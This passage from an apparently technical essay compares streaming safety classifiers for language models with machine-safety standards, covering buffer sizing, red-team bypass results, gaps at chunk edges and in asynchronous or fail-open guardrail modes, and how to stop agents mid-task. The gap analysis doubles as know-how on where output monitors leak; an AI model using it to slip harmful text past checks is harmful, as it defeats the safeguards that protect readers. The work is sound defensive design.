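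*NExT-Guard* (2026) presents a guard that tracks signals already present inside a language model and needs neither token labels nor further training. The argument for this design is that guards trained on token labels overfit to individual words, as the first detector in the letter example did with "illegal".

### Acting early or waiting

Kavumba and colleagues train a guard called StreamGuard to predict how harmful the rest of the reply is likely to be. For each prefix in the training data, four language models write four endings each. A whole-reply classifier scores each completed reply between 0 and 1, and the average of the 16 scores is the training target for that prefix.

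This resembles the first of the two tests for Qwen3Guard's boundary, but without the second, so the text so far need not be harmful in itself. A prefix such as "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no instructions yet, so a boundary detector may pass it. StreamGuard should score it high because most endings would be harmful. In the letter example, it might fire at "determined", before the reader learns anything about steam. It might also fire there if the next words were going to be "talk to a lawyer first", stopping the reply over harmful text the model was not going to write.

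Human annotators had marked 813 harmful replies for Qwen3Guard. StreamGuard flagged 92.6% of these by the end of the first harmful sentence, compared with 89.9% for Qwen3Guard's streaming version, and missed 4.9% altogether, compared with 7.9%. On a separate set of harmless replies that use the vocabulary of harmful ones, the two had false-alarm rates of 4.5% and 4.6%. On this evidence, prediction gave earlier stops without more false alarms.

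The timing test has a serious limitation, which Kavumba and colleagues mention in a footnote. In 91% of the 813 replies, the harmful sentence is the first one. The test therefore has few replies like the one about poaching, where a classifier has to pass a harmless opening and then detect the harm that follows. Every reply in the set is also harmful, so a detector that stopped everything at the first word would get a perfect score, but the false-alarm test rules out this explanation for a high score.

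The study also tested different ways of combining the 16 scores. Using the highest score makes a prefix look dangerous if even one ending is harmful, while using the lowest requires every ending to be harmful.

| Training target | Flagged on time | Missed | Harmless replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest of the 16 scores | 95.1% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| Average | 92.6% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Lowest | 82.5% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

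Moving from the average to the highest score raises timely stops by 2.5 points and false alarms by 2.3 points. Moving from the average to the lowest is a poor choice because it reduces timely stops by ten points and false alarms by only 0.4 points. The Streaming Content Monitor has the same trade-off, which depends on how many harmful tokens it waits for before flagging a reply. When Li and colleagues raised that number from one to ten, the share of flags that were correct rose from about 84% to 98%, but the share of harmful replies caught fell from about 99% to 91%. They suggest a low number for a children's service and a higher one for customer support.

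#### Judging by the sentence

Yu and colleagues argue that a single token carries too little meaning for a stable decision and that waiting for the whole reply is too late, so they check at the end of each chunk. They trained their guard, SentGuard, on StreamSafe, a dataset of about 62,000 full and partial conversations made from roughly 8,900 full ones. They cut each harmful reply off at several points and labelled the versions that end just before the first harmful sentence "safe" and those that end just after it "unsafe", so the classifier trains on many examples of the change from safe to unsafe.

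On the public benchmark WildGuardTest, a version of SentGuard trained only on full replies flagged 61% of harmful replies within the first two chunks. Adding the partial conversations to the training data raised this to 89%. Qwen3Guard's streaming version flagged 53%, with a slightly lower false-alarm rate of 4.0% against SentGuard's 4.5%.

Across five benchmarks, SentGuard flagged 90.5% of harmful replies within two chunks. It also wrongly flagged 7.41% of harmless replies at some point before they ended. The false-alarm rate varied across benchmarks, reaching 15.2% on Safe-RLHF.

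Two chunks are only about twenty tokens, so this is early detection. However, the measure counts a flag within the first two chunks as a success even if the harm begins in the fifth, so it rewards a guard for flagging an opening before any harm appears. SentGuard's "uncertain" verdict also counts as a flag in these tests.

A more capable general model doesn't solve the problem by itself. When Yu and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the same task without special training, it flagged 39% of the harmful replies in WildGuardTest within two chunks and wrongly flagged 16% of the harmless ones. Whole-reply guards did worse on StreamSafe's own test set, which includes the model's reasoning as well as its answers. Qwen3Guard's whole-reply version flagged 45% of the harmless replies there, compared with 13% for its streaming version.

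### Screening all of a service's traffic

A service that stopped 7% of its harmless replies would be close to unusable. Many of the harmless replies in these benchmarks concern dangerous subjects, so the rate on ordinary conversation would be lower, but the benchmarks don't show how much lower. Anthropic has published figures from real traffic, but they cover the much narrower task of detecting detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and don't apply to cases like the crisis conversation.

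Sharma and colleagues began with a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, which they called a constitution. Language models wrote training examples from it, and the researchers used these to train one classifier for prompts and another for replies. The first prototype was set to be very strict, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service. Paid testers spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get past it, but none found one approach that drew answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

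A later version, which dealt only with chemical weapons, was far more practical. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests it blocked over 95% of attempts to get past the safeguards, compared with 14% for the model's own training. The increase in refusals was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, so it affects chemistry students more than the average suggests.

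#### Reading the reply with the prompt

The original output classifier scored only the reply, and some replies look harmless unless they are read with the request they answer. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one that scores the prompt first and then, as the model generates the reply, scores prompt and reply together. This made the system harder to bypass but increased the computation the safeguards require by half.

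They reduced the computation needed by checking in two stages. A lightweight classifier screens everything and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate one that uses more compute. The first classifier can raise many false alarms because a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI uses a similar arrangement, except that its first stage detects a subject such as biology.

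In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations that estimates whether the exchange is harmful. Activations are the internal numbers a model computes for every token as it generates text. Because the model has to compute them anyway, the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, some 20,000 times as many.

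On real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, where the final score was a weighted average of the probe's score and the larger classifier's. The two models' errors were more independent of each other than those of two ordinary classifiers, and in tests the combination outperformed either one alone.

Testers tried to break each version in turn. In the table, a high-risk failure is an approach that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

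| System | Compute (original = 100) | High-risk failures found | Failures per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and reply together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

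The fall in compute is large enough to trust, but the failure rates are much less certain because they are based on so few failures. One more discovery would have doubled the final system's rate, making it equal to that of the two before it. The systems also guarded different models, although Cunningham and colleagues don't think this affected the comparison much. The table omits that experts working outside the paid programme eventually defeated the third system on a broad range of questions, using automated tools and considerable effort.

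The final system refused 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000, over a month of traffic ending on 1 January 2026, during which the classifiers ran in the background. This figure includes correct refusals, so the false-alarm rate must be lower. The 0.05% is not comparable with SentGuard's 7.41%, which comes from eight broad categories of harm and from test sets with a lot of borderline text.

Probes require access to a model's activations, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have. *Kelp* (2025) describes another lightweight guard of this kind, and ADTGuard also reads the model's internal states, choosing which layers to use at each token. Kavumba and colleagues object that such a guard is tied to the model it was trained on. A classifier that reads only text, by contrast, will work with any model.

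#### When the detector is right and the text still gets out

During testing of Anthropic's prototype, one report appeared to show that the classifiers had failed completely. Sharma and colleagues investigated and found that the output classifier had flagged the harmful replies, but the surrounding software had let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag. This was the same kind of fault as a broken wire behind an emergency stop button, and none of the accuracy figures for a classifier would have revealed it.

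## How much output to hold back before release

Correctly flagging harmful text protects the reader only if the service has not yet released that text when the stop takes effect, just as a light curtain protects a hand only if it is far enough from the die. ISO 13855 gives a formula for that distance, and a similar calculation shows how much text a chat service has to hold back.

### Placing a light curtain

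In the 2024 edition, the formula is

*S* = (*K* × *T*) + *DDS* + *Z*.

Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a manufacturer of safety equipment, explains the terms:

- *S* is the distance between the sensor and the hazard zone, in millimetres. It may never be less than 100 mm.
- *K* is the speed at which a person approaches: 2,000 mm per second for hands and arms, and 1,600 for walking. If the higher speed gives a distance over 500 mm, the designer may recalculate with the lower one, but may not go below 500 mm.
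- *T* is the time in seconds from detection to standstill. It includes the response time of the safety devices, the time the machine takes to stop and a tolerance. Designers who measure it take the highest of ten results.
- *DDS* is a single term for how far someone can reach past the sensor before it detects them.
- *Z* covers the particular installation, for example measurement errors or brakes that weaken.

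The 2010 edition had a simpler formula, *S* = (*K* × *T*) + *C*, in which *C* was the allowance for reach.

DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, gives a worked example in which a camera system above a robot stops it when someone comes too close. A person walking at 1,600 mm per second covers 480 mm in the 0.3 seconds the robot takes to stop. The rest of the safety distance depends on the smallest object the cameras reliably detect.

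| Smallest object detected | Speed × time | Reach before detection | Other allowances | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 mm | 480 mm | 850 mm | 250 mm | 1,580 mm |
| 70 mm | 480 mm | 850 mm | 120 mm | 1,450 mm |
| 55 mm | 480 mm | 388 mm | 105 mm | 973 mm |

At 70 mm the system can miss an arm, so the designer has to allow for the full length of an outstretched arm. At 55 mm it typically detects the upper arm, so only the forearm and hand can get through undetected. Changing from 70 mm to 55 mm shortens the required distance by 477 mm, while halving the stopping time would shorten it by only 240 mm.

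### The same sum for text

Because ISO (2024) excludes ejected material from ISO 13855, the version for text below has no official standing.

Suppose a model generates *r* = 80 tokens a second, and a reply turns harmful after token 100. The classifier can't recognise the harm until it has *c* = 30 tokens of the harmful passage, which takes it to token 130. It then takes *T* = 0.25 seconds to score that token and block its release. Meanwhile the model generates another 20 tokens and reaches token 150. To keep the whole passage from the reader, the service must still be holding tokens 101 to 150. The size of the hold-back buffer is therefore

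*B* = *r* × *T* + *c* = 80 × 0.25 + 30 = 50 tokens.

Without a buffer, those 50 tokens reach the reader. A buffer that holds them back delays the text by *B*/*r* = 0.625 seconds. The reader notices this delay only at the start, because the text then arrives at its usual speed. These inputs are illustrative, and a real service would have to measure its own.

The formula has no counterpart to *Z*, so a careful designer would add a margin, using the model's fastest speed and the slowest check. ISO's ten measurements would be too few for a service that handles millions of replies, because they would probably miss a delay that affects one check in a thousand.

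Software can also keep a token in a buffer until the classifier returns a verdict, as SentGuard's waiting buffer does, whereas a light curtain can't hold a hand still while the press ram slows down. A slow check then makes the reader wait longer but doesn't let unchecked text through. Waiting for the verdict accounts for *T* but not for *c*. A classifier that has only the first ten tokens of a harmful passage may pass them because they still look harmless, and the service will release them. To prevent this, the service has to hold back the newest *c* tokens even after the classifier has passed them.

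A service can hold back less if a reader can do nothing with the first *m* tokens of a harmful passage. The buffer then needs only *B* − *m* tokens, or none if *m* is larger than *B*. *m* could be several hundred for a beginner reading the twelve-step procedure that fails without its last four steps, but it is close to zero in the crisis conversation.

### Why a faster classifier may not help

Developers have already reduced the time a check takes. Microsoft estimates that guardrails in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, add about 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point where they run. A model producing 80 tokens a second would generate four to eight tokens in that time. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports 50 to 90 milliseconds for separate classifiers with seven to nine billion parameters, and about 4 milliseconds for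 a probe that shares the main model's computation. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar probe that adds less than 0.5% to the cost of serving the model. Some guards are far slower. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) cites a range of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn, and the slowest would add 114 tokens to the buffer.

*T* includes the time the classifier takes, any network delay, and the time the stop command takes to work. For a fleet of agents, it also includes the time the command takes to reach every agent. In the test of Anthropic's prototype where 128 tokens got out after the flag, the delay after the flag would have been 1.6 seconds at 80 tokens a second, however fast the classifier was.

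Once *T* is small, *c* makes up most of the buffer. The table below uses illustrative values of *c* for four kinds of harm and shows the effect of making the whole process of checking and blocking ten times faster.

| Harm | *c* | Buffer and delay at *T* = 0.25 s | Buffer and delay at *T* = 0.025 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leaked password | 5 | 25 tokens, 0.31 s | 7 tokens, 0.09 s |
| A sentence encouraging self-harm | 15 | 35 tokens, 0.44 s | 17 tokens, 0.21 s |
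| A dangerous instruction | 30 | 50 tokens, 0.63 s | 32 tokens, 0.40 s |
| A procedure whose steps look harmless one by one | 200 | 220 tokens, 2.75 s | 202 tokens, 2.53 s |

The extra speed cuts the buffer for the password by nearly three quarters but the buffer for the procedure by only 8%. One buffer normally has to serve all four harms, so the provider must either size it for the harm that takes longest to recognise or accept that some harms will partly get through.

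A better classifier can reduce *c*, but only to the point where the text shows whether the reply is harmful. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of a reply that begins "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could still become a refusal or a detailed procedure. A guard that predicts the rest of a reply, like StreamGuard, can act sooner, but it risks stopping a harmless one.

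The stopping rule also affects *c*. HaloGuard 2.0 stops a reply when one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70, so this adds at most one token to the wait. Lenin and colleagues rejected rules that need a long run of high scores or an average over many tokens. Such rules do well on benchmarks with long harmful replies, but they can't catch a harmful answer of one to three tokens.

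#### Measuring how much text the classifier needs

Yu and colleagues provide some evidence that *c* varies with the material. Within the first chunk of a reply (about ten tokens), SentGuard flagged 96% of the harmful replies in Safe-RLHF, 76% in BeaverTails and 55% in StreamSafe. The guard was the same each time, so its speed can't explain the difference. But the chunk is counted from the start of the reply, and the harm may begin later in StreamSafe.

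A classifier can also appear to need very little of the reply because it is effectively classifying the prompt. Lenin and colleagues found that 97.8% of the harmful replies in their first training set were harmful from the first token, which let a guard score well without using the reply. When they tested the guard on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, it handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. Further training on about 106,000 replies designed around its mistakes, followed by averaging the old and new models, cut false alarms by 38%.

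*NExT-Guard* found that two streaming guards, Qwen3Guard's and the Streaming Content Monitor, tended to fire before the first unsafe token, which human annotators had marked in 300 replies. A provider that took these early flags as evidence of a small *c* would make its buffer too short for replies that turn harmful without any warning in the prompt or the reply's opening.

To measure *c* properly, a provider needs replies in which someone has marked where the harm begins, with plenty of harmless text before that point. It can then count the tokens between the mark and the flag, and treat flags before the mark as false alarms. SingStreamBench, a benchmark that accompanies SingProbe, tests whether a guard stays inactive during the harmless opening and then responds promptly.

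### What cloud services offer

Companies that build chatbots on a cloud service usually choose between two ways of checking a streamed reply. In blocking mode, the service holds each piece of text until it passes the check. In asynchronous mode, the service sends text immediately and checks it in the background.

| Service | Default for streamed replies | Alternative | Stated size |
|---|---|---|---|
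| Azure OpenAI | Check, then release | Release, then check | In the asynchronous mode, a signal within about 1,000 characters |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Check, then release | Release, then check | None |
| NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails | Release, then check | Check, then release | Chunks of 200 tokens, plus 50 tokens of earlier context |

Microsoft's *Content streaming* recommends the blocking mode for uses such as customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. It suggests the asynchronous mode for internal development tools and creative writing assistants, where low latency is critical and the application can remove text later. The asynchronous mode is now open to all customers, but in 2024 it was a preview for approved customers only, according to an older Microsoft page, *Content filtering*.

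In Microsoft's sample data, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the filter for copyrighted text stops the reply. The stop signal covers characters 65 to 1,056, and in this mode the service has already sent all of them. A thousand characters of English is roughly 250 tokens, or about three seconds of output at 80 tokens a second.

Blocking mode can also let unchecked text reach the reader, despite the buffer. According to Microsoft's 2024 page, if the filter is down or can't finish in time, the request still completes without filtering, and the application has to check for an error message to find out.

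AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* warns that Bedrock's asynchronous mode doesn't support masking sensitive information. This makes sense, because a service can't mask a card number it has already sent.

When a developer turns on streaming with output checks, NVIDIA's software sends each chunk to the reader before checking it, unless the developer turns off the `stream_first` setting, according to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*. This is the opposite default from the other two. Streaming with output checks is off by default, and if the developer leaves it off, the software checks the whole reply before showing any of it, according to NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer*.

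#### Harm at the edge of a chunk

Turning `stream_first` off makes NeMo Guardrails check each chunk before release, but a 200-token chunk gives less protection than a buffer that always holds the latest 200 tokens. Suppose again that the classifier needs 30 tokens of a harmful passage to recognise it. If the passage begins 20 tokens before the end of a chunk, that chunk may pass the check and reach the reader. The 50 tokens of context let the classifier recognise the harm at the next check, but the reader already has the first 20 tokens.

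If harm is equally likely to begin anywhere in a chunk, about 15% of harmful passages will begin too near the end of a 200-token chunk for the classifier to recognise them in time. With the 50-token chunks in NVIDIA's low-latency example, about 60% will. NVIDIA similarly warns that 128-token chunks reduce the delay but may miss violations that span two chunks. Kong, which makes software that sits between an application and its model, also lets developers set how many tokens to collect before each check. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* notes that a smaller buffer allows faster rejection but may need more calls to the checking service.

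A developer could close this gap by releasing only the first 170 tokens of a checked chunk and keeping the last 30 for the next check. The reader would barely notice, because 170 tokens take much longer to read than the next chunk takes to generate.

Delay still pushes developers towards weaker settings. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for Azure replies that arrive slowly and in large pieces, lists switching the content filter from its default to asynchronous mode as a solution some users have reported. This removes the buffer, so the text streams smoothly.

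### Deleting text after display

For the asynchronous mode, Microsoft advises developers to remove harmful text from the screen when the delayed signal arrives. NVIDIA leaves this to the application. Some chat products delete a reply after it has started to appear and put a short notice in its place.

Deletion reduces exposure because text arrives much faster than people read. Someone reading four words a second will have read only about twelve words of a passage that disappears after three seconds. This may help a child who comes across something disturbing by accident.

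Deleting a reply after release is still not a guard. The 2025 draft of ISO 12100 notes that a movable guard working alone is effective only when "closed", and deleting a released reply is like closing the guard after a fragment has flown out. A reader who wants the instructions can copy them, photograph the screen or record the stream. If the recipient is another program, it may have stored or acted on the text before the signal to delete it arrives. The provider also may not control the deletion, since a company that rents a model has to write the code that removes the text from its own app.

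Twelve words can also be enough to do harm. In the crisis conversation, they could be the whole sentence about the person's family, and the person would then see the reply vanish. At best, deletion limits harm after a safeguard has failed, so a provider shouldn't count deleted text as blocked when it calculates how often its safeguard works.

### Speech and images

In live speech, the release point is the moment the sound plays, and listeners notice even a short silence before an answer. The length of that silence depends on how the system produces the speech.

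Some systems generate text first and then convert it to speech. With the earlier figures, the model fills the 50-token buffer in 0.625 seconds, and the voice can then start. At 150 words a minute, the voice speaks about 3.3 tokens a second, so after two seconds of speech it has spoken about seven tokens while the model has generated another 160. The classifier then has more time than it needs, and the only drawback is the pause at the start. A developer who finds that pause too long could fill it with a short phrase that has already passed the check.

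Other systems generate sound directly. If one produces speech only as fast as it plays, *r* falls to about 3.3 tokens a second while *c* remains 30. The delay, *T* + *c*/*r*, rises to more than nine seconds, which is too long for conversation. The provider then has to generate speech ahead of playback, shorten the buffer and miss more harmful output, or rely more on checking what the user said. Detection may also be harder. Yu and colleagues, whose guard handles only text, point out that harmful audio can run on without clear sentence boundaries, so developers would need another way to divide it into chunks.

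Images are easier, because a service can finish the picture and check all of it before anyone sees it. No later output can change its meaning, so *c* no longer matters and the check adds only *T* to the wait. A quarter of a second makes little difference to someone who has already waited several seconds for a picture. A service loses this advantage if it shows previews while the picture is forming, because each preview is a release point and needs its own check.

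## Choosing how to stop and what state to leave behind

When a classifier stops a reply, a hold-back buffer may have kept the harmful part off the screen, but the reader is still waiting for an answer. An agent may be stopped halfway through paying a bill. Machine designers have a similar problem, because a machine that stops in the wrong way or position can injure someone. They choose between three kinds of stop and work out beforehand what condition each will leave the machine in.

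### Three ways to stop a machine

The stop categories come from IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines. The motor manufacturer JVL summarises them in one of its manuals:

- **Category 0** immediately removes power from the motors and other parts that produce motion. The standard calls this an uncontrolled stop.
- **Category 1** keeps the power on while the control system brings the machine to rest, then removes it.
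- **Category 2** also brings the machine to rest under control, but leaves the power on afterwards.

In a category 0 stop, each joint of a robot arm brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on its path while it slows down. This is more predictable for someone standing nearby, but it depends on a working controller. Universal Robots therefore uses category 0 when the arm exceeds a safety limit or when the safety-related part of the control system has a fault.

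An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, and the designer chooses between them after a risk assessment, as JVL explains. Category 2 is unsuitable because the machine still has power and a fault could set it moving again.

A category 1 stop can also fail while the machine is slowing down. Schneider Electric, which makes industrial drives, warns that the controlled part of this stop is "not safety-relevant", so a designer shouldn't count on it to protect anyone. A common precaution is a timer that cuts the power after a fixed delay, whether or not the machine has stopped.

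### When cutting the power is dangerous

Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop must end hazardous movement "without creating additional hazards and without any further intervention". Simply cutting the power often fails this requirement.

Some machines move a heavy tool or load up and down on a vertical axis. Once the power is off, usually only a brake inside the motor holds the load up. Wear or oil can weaken that brake until the load sinks or falls, according to DGUV's *Gravity-loaded axes* (2021). Where the risk assessment permits, DGUV prefers a category 1 stop, in which the motor does most of the slowing and the brake wears less. It advises that, before maintenance, workers prop the axis up or lower it to its lowest point, where it stays safe without power or a brake.

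A magnetic chuck holds a steel workpiece in place while a tool cuts or grinds it. If the magnet lost power while the tool was still spinning, the workpiece could fly off. ISO notes that chucks and braking devices may have to keep running during an emergency stop. The stop also must not interfere with fire suppression or the release of trapped people. A good stop may therefore cut power to one part of a machine and keep it on in another.

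Designers have to settle all this in advance, because ISO 13850 requires a stop that people can trigger without first considering its effects, such as what will happen to the magnet.

In the drafts of ISO 12100, the new wording for interlocking guards also covers the state the machine is left in. A press that stopped with its ram held up by a weak brake would have satisfied the 2010 edition's stop command, but it would not satisfy the 2025 draft's command to reach a safe state.

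### Four ways to end a reply

A bare cut, the equivalent of a category 0 stop, can make a harmless reply dangerous. Suppose someone with toothache asks about a painkiller, and the model generates this sentence:

> Take two tablets every four hours if you need them, but no more than eight in 24 hours.

Suppose a model is writing "Take two tablets every four hours, but no more than eight a day." A classifier that looks for talk of overdoses might fire at "no more than eight". If the reply then ends at the comma, the reader has instructions that allow twelve tablets a day, four more than the limit. The interruption makes a safe sentence unsafe, even though everything left on the screen is correct.

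In the other case, a person in crisis has just told a chatbot that they want to die. The reply begins, "I'm glad you told me. The most important thing right now is", and then stops. No harmful text has reached the person, but they may take the silence as a rejection, or wait for an answer that isn't coming.

#### Cut at once

Despite these cases, a strong argument for an immediate cut is that it needs nothing more from the model, so it works even if the model is producing nonsense or someone has manipulated it. If the next few words could supply the missing ingredient of a weapon, the provider should accept an unfinished sentence.

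#### Finish the sentence and close

This is closer to a category 1 stop, and it would have solved the painkiller problem. But the model whose output triggered the stop would be generating the ending.

A service with a hold-back buffer can often avoid this. If the harmful passage begins with a new sentence, the buffer already holds the end of the previous one, so the service can release the text up to that full stop and discard the rest. It has to estimate where the harm began, because a classifier usually fires some way into the passage. With the earlier figure of 30 tokens for recognising a dangerous instruction, the service would go back at least 30 tokens from where the classifier fired, then to the nearest full stop before that.

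Releasing text only in whole sentences is simpler still, and the painkiller sentence would appear complete or not at all. The delay is small, because a 20-token sentence takes a quarter of a second to generate at 80 tokens a second.

Letting the model finish its sentence before stopping doesn't help if the next sentence contains a warning. If a reply tells the reader to unscrew a light switch and then to turn off the electricity first, stopping between the two is dangerous. The developer can train or instruct the model to put warnings before the steps they apply to, which makes more stopping points safe. This counts as inherently safe design, although its reliability depends on how consistently the model does it.

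#### Replace the text with a safe message

The service can end the reply with a message that staff wrote and checked beforehand. The message doesn't depend on the model, and it can prevent some of the harm from cutting the reply off. After the painkiller fragment, it could tell the reader that the answer is incomplete and shouldn't be followed, and that they can find the correct dose on the packet or ask a pharmacist.

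For the person in crisis, the message could acknowledge what they said, give a phone number and offer to connect them with someone. Telling them they had breached the usage policy would be cruel. The message therefore has to depend on why the classifier fired, or be general enough to be acceptable to anyone.

#### Hand over to a weaker model

Anthropic chose this option when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The classifiers looked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, meaning training another model on Fable's outputs. When they flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and the service told the user. Anthropic called this "a far better experience than an outright refusal" and reported that the fallback happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

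The main argument for a handover is that it reduces the harm from false alarms. Anthropic had set the classifiers to be cautious, knowing they would catch some harmless requests. With a handover, a biology student whose question triggers a classifier still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. The provider can then use a lower threshold than it could if every false alarm ended in a refusal.

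Handing over to a weaker model reduces risk only if the harm depends on the stronger model's abilities. A weaker model may be unable to design a dangerous virus, but writing a sentence that encourages self-harm takes no special ability. In the crisis conversation, the weaker model might be worse at noticing distress.

The right substitute also depends on the subject. By August 2026, flagged biology requests to Fable 5 went to Claude Opus 5. For the later Claude Opus 5.5, flagged biology requests go to Opus 5 and cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract these models' internal reasoning, with no substitute. If users turn off automatic switching, a request that would have gone to another model pauses the conversation instead, and the user can edit it or send it to a weaker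 model. This resembles a category 2 stop, because the conversation stays open and waits for a person.

Anthropic originally planned not to tell users about the safeguard on requests about developing frontier language models. According to Fable 5's system card, the document describing the model's testing and safeguards, the model's effectiveness on these requests would be limited without notice to the user. After an outcry, Anthropic told *Wired* that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted two days after the launch. A hidden safeguard like this leaves users worse informed than a refusal does, because they may take deliberately weakened code for the model's best work and build on it.

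#### What happens to the half already written

A handover can also occur partway through a streamed reply. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the weaker model continues from the text the stronger one has generated, and that a marker in the response names both models. The text already sent stays in place, so the handover protects the reader only from what the stronger model would have generated next.

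If the reply isn't streamed, the service drops the unfinished text and the weaker model starts again without it. This leaves the conversation in a cleaner state and avoids having the weaker model complete a passage that the first model should never have begun.

The substitute may also be overloaded, in which case Anthropic's service returns the original refusal. An application that relies on a handover therefore still needs a message written in advance, just as a vertical axis with a good brake may still need a prop.

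### How the calling software learns of the halt

Many chatbots run on a model that another company hosts. The chatbot's software sends a request through an application programming interface (API) and receives the reply as a series of small messages called events. When a classifier ends the reply, the software has to recognise this before it can show the reader anything sensible.

According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, an event near the end of the API's stream gives the stop reason as "refusal", along with a category, such as "cyber" or "bio", and a short explanation. The API returns the response with HTTP status code 200, which means success, so a monitoring system that counts only errors will miss every refusal. In a batch, a refused request also comes back with the result "succeeded".

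The category is sometimes empty, so developers can't always match the message to the subject. Anthropic also leaves it to them to provide a friendly message, so an application with no code for refusals may show only a reply that stops.

Anthropic tells developers to treat partial output as incomplete and discard it. This is easy when the text is going into a file or another program, because the developer's code can wait for the stop reason before using any of it. If a reader has already seen the text, discarding it means deleting it from the screen, but the reader may still remember it.

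Anthropic warns that after a refusal, further refusals will follow unless the developer removes or rephrases the message that triggered it, or clears the conversation history. Suppose a classifier has cut off the reply to the person in crisis, who then writes, "Are you still there?" This message will probably get a refusal too if the application has kept the history unchanged, but if it has cleared the history, the model will reply with no record of what the person said. An application that may have such conversations should keep a separate copy of the conversation so that a trained person can take over without asking the user to explain everything again.

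In Anthropic's hosted service for agents, the session goes idle when a classifier refuses a turn, but the stop reason may be "end_turn", which also marks a turn that ended normally. Anthropic therefore tells developers to check a second field for the refusal. A program that reads only the stop reason could record a half-finished task as complete.

### Stopping an agent between steps

Suppose an agent moves £500 between two accounts in a company's database. It subtracts £500 from the first account and then adds £500 to the second. If someone halts the agent between these two writes, the £500 disappears from the records.

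Databases solve this problem with transactions. A transaction groups several writes, and the database makes them permanent only when the program tells it to commit them. If the program stops before then, the database discards them all. The agent changing ten thousand customer records could use one transaction per record. A halt at record forty would then leave that record either unchanged or fully changed.

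A single transaction for all ten thousand records would allow the whole job to be cancelled, but it could also lock those records for minutes while the model decides what to do. Transactions work best when the model has finished deciding and the agent program makes a few quick writes.

#### A payment in three steps

A transaction in the company's database can't include a bank or an email service. Suppose an agent pays a supplier's invoice for £8,000 in three steps:

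1. It marks the invoice "payment started" in the company's ledger.
2. It orders the bank to send the money.
3. It marks the invoice "paid".

For an agent, the equivalent of power is its ability to act, which means the running model and the credentials the agent program holds. The table shows what each stop category would leave behind.

| Stop arrives | Category 0 | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
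| After step 1 | The invoice stays marked "payment started", and no payment is on its way | The agent program removes the mark, then gives up its credentials | The agent program pauses and keeps its credentials |
| During step 2 | The bank may complete the transfer, but the ledger won't show it | The agent program waits for the bank's answer, records it, then gives up its credentials | The agent program records the answer and can still cancel or continue |
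| After step 2 | The supplier has the money, but the ledger doesn't show it | The agent program marks the invoice "paid", then gives up its credentials | The agent program marks the invoice "paid" and waits |

The second row is the hardest case because the transfer is an in-flight action. A category 0 stop halts the agent but does not stop the bank from completing the transfer. A clerk who later sees the invoice still marked unpaid may pay it again.

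Category 1 is usually the best choice for a payment, with two precautions. The agent program should carry out the controlled part of the stop, because the model may be the reason for the stop and asking it to tidy up gives it another chance to act. The stop also needs a time limit, like the timer on a machine. If the bank normally answers within five seconds, the agent program might wait thirty, then mark the payment "outcome unknown" and give up its credentials. A person can then check with the bank before anyone pays again.

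Category 0 is better when each further second does more damage than an abrupt stop would. For example, an agent copying customer records to a stranger's server should lose its connection at once, even if that leaves a half-copied file. The same applies if an intruder may have taken over the agent program, since nobody can then trust it to stop in an orderly way. Category 2 is useful for pausing an agent to inspect its work, but it is a poor emergency stop because it leaves the agent's credentials live.

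As a compromise modeled on the magnetic chuck, the developer can give the agent program one credential for making payments and another that can only check a payment's status, cancel it and update the ledger. A stop revokes the payment credential immediately but leaves the limited one until the records are in order. If the bank doesn't offer a limited credential, a separate program that the model can't control could do the checking.

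#### Paying twice after a handover

Handing an agent's work to a weaker model creates another risk. When the switch happens partway through a streamed response, Anthropic passes only the text generated so far to the second model. It also tells developers to drop any tool calls from the first model that their own software was meant to run.

Some agent programs start a tool call while the response is still streaming. Such a program might have sent the £8,000 before the handover. The second model would have no record of the payment and might request it again. The agent program should therefore keep its own log of actions. It can also attach a unique number to each payment, so that a bank that supports this will recognise a repeated order and carry it out only once.

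### Undoing finished steps

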